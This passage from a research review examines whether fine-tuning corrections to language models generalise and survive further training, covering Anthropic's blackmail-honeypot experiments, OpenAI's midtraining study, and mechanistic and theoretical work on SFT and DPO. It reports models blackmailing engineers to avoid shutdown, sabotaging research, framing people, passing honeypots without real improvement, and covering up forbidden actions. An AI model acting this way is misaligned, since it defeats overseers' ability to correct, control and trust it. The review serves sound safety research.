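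Other disagreements are about evidence. More sampling could show whether the base model was unable to solve the problems that Chen and colleagues counted as newly solvable, or could solve them but rarely did. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much longer reinforcement learning would eventually outperform the base model at every number of tries.

The hardest factual question is where a newly seen behaviour came from. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) notes that it is usually unclear whether the base model lacked the behaviour, produced it very rarely or had examples of it in its pretraining text. The study avoids the problem by pretraining a small model on a made-up set of rules, so the researchers can classify every step the model takes. Such a complete check is much harder for a model pretrained on trillions of tokens from the web.

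## Do corrections carry over to new situations, and do they last?

If fine-tuning mostly redirects a model, the behaviour it corrects may still be there and may return in situations the training did not cover or after further training. Researchers have found signs of both. How far a correction carries over depends heavily on what the training examples contain. There is some evidence that corrections made with RLHF carry over better than those made with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but that RLHF makes answers less varied. There is almost no evidence on which method's corrections last longer.

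### Training Claude not to blackmail people

In 2025, Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas where they could act on their own, and some, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the Claude 4 models' behavior mostly to a gap in their training. Nearly all of their safety data was for RLHF on chat conversations in which the model had no tools. That training had been enough for chatbots, but it did not carry over to a model that could read a company's email and send its own.

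The researchers tried to fix the problem in Claude Sonnet 4 with several sets of demonstrations, all written by Claude models. They measured how often the model misbehaved in three "honeypots", scenarios that offer an unethical way to reach a goal. The three involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Demonstrations | Tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
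| Claude avoids similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of that kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set contained about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a temptation much like those in the test, yet training on them removed only a third of the misbehaviour. For the second set, the researchers generated answers with extra instructions in the prompt, such as a reminder to be open and to respect established rules, then deleted those instructions before training. These answers discussed why the unethical option was wrong, whereas the earlier answers had often ignored that option. This may have mattered partly because SFT weights every token equally, and an answer that mostly carries on with the job contains few tokens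 about the choice the researchers wanted to teach.

The researchers also chose demonstrations using scores from the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but these worked even worse than the first set. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging good behaviour in such situations. If so, the demonstrations inherited a gap in the comparisons used to train the reward model.

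The advice set did as well as the largest honeypot set with about 1/28 as much text. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to let automated defences act without human approval. Claude declines to pick a number, leaves the decision to the grid's staff and regulators, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

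The quality of the answers mattered more than the choice of subject. Claude drafted each answer and rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as with no training.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that demonstrating good behaviour is often not enough, and that a model should also learn the reasons for it. Their best examples were still ordinary demonstrations, each a prompt with an answer to reproduce, so the result is about what to put in a demonstration rather than an alternative to demonstrations. The reasons may not explain all of the improvement, since rewriting an answer can improve it in other ways.

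#### Separate audits

A low honeypot score could mean only that the model had learned to pass honeypots, so the researchers also ran an automated audit covering a broader range of situations. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on advice did best of the models compared. Anthropic had used honeypot training in two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with the newer training.

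A correction that improves a test score without improving behaviour elsewhere can be worse than no correction, because it makes the remaining problem harder to detect. The advice set avoids this kind of narrow improvement better, but it is more like the honeypots than it may seem. Many of the users in its examples could get what they want by breaking a rule or evading oversight, which is also the temptation in the honeypots. The researchers also tracked the same three honeypot scores while trying many versions of their datasets, so the audit is more convincing than those scores.

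### Documents and stories about well-behaved AIs

Another Anthropic experiment suggests that safety training had linked good behaviour to a particular character. Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think that, in unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave.

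They tried to change those expectations directly by training base models on machine-written documents in the style of pretraining text. Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others told stories about AIs that act well. They then gave the models a short round of ordinary chat training. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many described events no more dramatic than a difficult conversation.

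A large mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. This approach needs a lot of text. One collection of over 300 million tokens, a hundred times the size of the advice set, lowered the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%, though the rate was still falling as the researchers added more text.

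The researchers also turned the same documents into questions and answers. Models trained on these recalled less of the constitution and produced more false details about it than models trained on the documents. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that demonstrations containing facts new to the model can make it more likely to hallucinate. A document can teach the fact without also training the assistant to make unsupported claims.

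#### A less encouraging result from OpenAI

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports a similar experiment with a different outcome. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action and another on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong one, with about 340 million tokens in each set. A third copy got neither set. All three then went through SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

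On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. In realistic conversations, the differences mostly disappeared. The models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as the untreated copy, and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did best on one test. When the models worked as agents, their average scores were about the same.

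The researchers suggest that any text about AI misbehaviour may make the subject more prominent to the model, however the stories end. Blackmail was an exception because the model trained on good examples did better than the one trained on bad examples. This agrees with Anthropic's result on the same kind of test.

The two companies' experiments differ in too many ways for us to tell which difference matters. Anthropic's documents explained a whole character and its values, while OpenAI's described AIs choosing between two actions. Anthropic also followed the documents with training in which the model played Claude, so the model had a character to connect the documents to.

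#### After reinforcement learning

Kutasov and colleagues checked whether their improvements survived reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had been trained on the constitution documents, and then used reinforcement learning to train all four to avoid harm. The three kept their lead and continued to improve. But this later training had the same aim as the correction, so it was a mild test of whether the correction lasts. In August 2026, Anthropic tested automated methods for fixing alignment failures, but says it did not check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

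In December, Lindsey (2026), a researcher at the company, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His team studies what happens inside models, and one reason he gives for its new priorities is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. His account suggests that the best methods in *Teaching Claude Why* had not solved the general problem. This is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why* itself, where those methods stood out because most of the alternatives carried over badly.

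### What changes inside a model

Studies of models' internal workings suggest that fine-tuning often leaves the cause of bad behaviour in place, so the behaviour is more likely to return than if the cause had been removed.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked at this for comparisons. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, and began by finding the parts of it that promote toxic language. At each layer, a language model adds a sum of fixed vectors to its running representation of the text, $x$:

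$$m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + \cdots + m_n v_n, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i).$$

Each $v_i$ makes certain words more likely. Its partner $k_i$ determines when this happens, because the function $f$ gives a large $m_i$ only when $x$ points in a similar direction to $k_i$. The researchers found several vectors that made insults or swear words more likely.

They then trained the model with DPO on pairs of continuations, one ordinary and one toxic. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke extremely toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet training barely changed any set of parameters, including the toxic vectors and their partners. Many tiny changes across the layers together shifted $x$ away from the directions that activate the toxic vectors. If $x \cdot k_i$ drops from 2 to 0.5 and $f$ leaves positive numbers roughly as they are, the same vector has a quarter of its former effect.

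The model's word choices show the same thing. The original model's most likely next word after "You are such a piece of" was a swear word. After DPO, the most likely word was "work", but the swear word still ranked third. Since the toxic vectors remained, Lee and colleagues could easily reactivate them and undo the correction.

A follow-up, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), found that the change was less targeted than this account implies. Between 52% and 58% of the units in the models' feed-forward layers, which contain these vectors, contributed less to toxicity after DPO, and the rest contributed more. The size of the change in a unit's activity was unrelated to how toxic its vector was. The lower toxicity score was the net result of many small shifts that partly cancelled out.

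#### Layers that SFT changes most

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base models of 1 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had been further trained only by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations. In the largest model, the internal representations before and after SFT had a similarity above 0.98 for most of the network, falling to about 0.94 in the last layer. Some of that fall is expected, because each layer passes its changes on to the next. But when the researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model themselves, its parameters also changed about twice as much in the final layer as in the early ones.

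The next experiment complicates the idea that SFT changes only the surface, which this result seems to support. The researchers divided the layers into five blocks and trained one or more blocks at a time on school mathematics, keeping the number of adjustable weights about the same. Training only the block nearest the output gave poor results. In a 7-billion-parameter model, training a single block between the first and last reached 37.5%, compared with 28% for training spread over all the layers. The layers that change most are therefore not necessarily the best ones to change. Laubrock's finding that some effects of fine-tuning came from early layers is consistent with this.

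We can't tell from these studies whether demonstrations or comparisons change a model more deeply, because one examined DPO on toxicity in small models, and the other examined SFT and deliberately left out models trained on comparisons. Small changes to the parameters are also weak evidence that a correction is shallow, since a model has so many parameters that these changes can add up to very different behaviour.

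### Why corrections weaken under further training

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a model again after its safety training. Researchers have repeatedly found that this can weaken the effects of the safety training, sometimes even when the new data is harmless. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation of why this happens when the later training is SFT.

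Let $S$ be the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer. In the simplest version of their theory, where an answer is a single word, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes $S$ by

$$\Delta S = \eta\, S(1-S)\,\big[D - S\,N_+ + (1-S)\,N_-\big].$$

$D$ is the pull of the new training data, which is positive if the data favours acceptable answers and close to zero if the data is unrelated to them. $N_+$ measures how narrow the model's acceptable answers are. It is the sum of their squared shares, so it equals 1 if the model always uses the same acceptable answer and 0.1 if it uses ten equally often. $N_-$ is the same measure for unacceptable answers.

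The researchers call the last two terms together the rebound force, which depends only on the model's present state. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time, and its unacceptable answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If it always refuses in the same way, the rebound is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If it has ten equally common ways of refusing, the rebound is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, about one-eleventh as strong.

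Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reduces the probability of answers other than the demonstrated one, especially the most likely ones. If the model gives a single refusal a probability of 90%, that probability falls very sharply, but if it gives ten refusals 9% each, each probability falls only slightly. The full theory also covers longer answers and includes a measure of how strongly training on one prompt affects the model's answer to another.

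The formula also applies to bad behavior. A model that nearly always misbehaves in the same way has a large positive rebound, so it should improve quickly with ordinary training.

#### Tests of the theory

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models to give safe answers, then trained them on unsafe ones. The models quickly fell back to their original level of safety, however long the first stage had lasted. Models first trained to misbehave recovered just as quickly when trained on harmless data.

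The researchers also trained models on four sets of safe answers, ranging from one fixed refusal to refusals in many styles. Training on more varied refusals made models safer. Among models that started equally safe, those trained on more varied refusals also lost their safety more slowly during later training, even when it used only ordinary instructions. A developer who buys demonstrations of refusals should ask for variety, which costs little extra when another model writes them.

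After the researchers undid the first correction, the models relearned it faster than they had first learned it, and the longer the original training, the faster they relearned. A model that had learned to misbehave and then gone through corrective training could also quickly start misbehaving again, even though its behaviour in tests looked normal. Behavioural tests are therefore not enough to show that a correction has removed the tendency to misbehave.

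The researchers could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size, so the experiments show only that the models behaved as the theory predicts. The theory also assumes fairly short training on limited data, so it may not hold for the far larger training runs of a leading developer. Huang and colleagues leave DPO and RLHF to future work.

### Comparing the two kinds of data directly

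The best-known comparison of SFT and RLHF on both transfer and variety is *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Kirk and colleagues trained models to summarise and to follow instructions, then tested them on material increasingly unlike the training data. For example, the summarisation models learned from Reddit posts and were then tested on news articles. RLHF did better than SFT on new kinds of input, and its advantage tended to grow as the material differed more from the training data.

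However, the RLHF model gave much less varied answers when sampled several times on the same prompt. This is expected because reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the answers that score best.

Later researchers have disputed how much of a loss this is. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula and colleagues (2025) counted only differences between usable answers. By that measure, models trained on preferences were more varied than SFT models, because more of their answers were usable. For example, a model that writes forty different stories, all readable, offers a reader more choice than one that writes a hundred different stories of which ten are readable.

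Neither study isolates the effect of comparisons. Kirk and colleagues' RLHF models went through SFT first, so they learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, and the extra training also used a different method. The method alone can affect variety. Wulfmeier and colleagues used a different method on the same demonstrations and got more varied answers than SFT did. Research on whether reinforcement learning generalises better in mathematics doesn't settle the question either, because it mostly relies on answers a program can check rather than on comparisons.

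For the kind of misbehaviour Anthropic studied, there is only a remark by Kutasov and colleagues that they have used the same prompts for reinforcement learning, with suitable rewards, and seen similar effects. They give no figures and don't say whether the rewards came from comparisons.

No study seems to have directly compared how long the two kinds of correction last. Huang and colleagues used demonstrations at every stage, and Lee and colleagues undid a correction made with comparisons but did not try the same with one made by SFT. The rebound formula suggests the hypothesis that if preference fine-tuning makes a model's acceptable answers more alike, later SFT should weaken the correction faster. Testing this would require correcting one model with demonstrations and another with comparisons on the same prompts until they behave equally well, then giving both the same further training.
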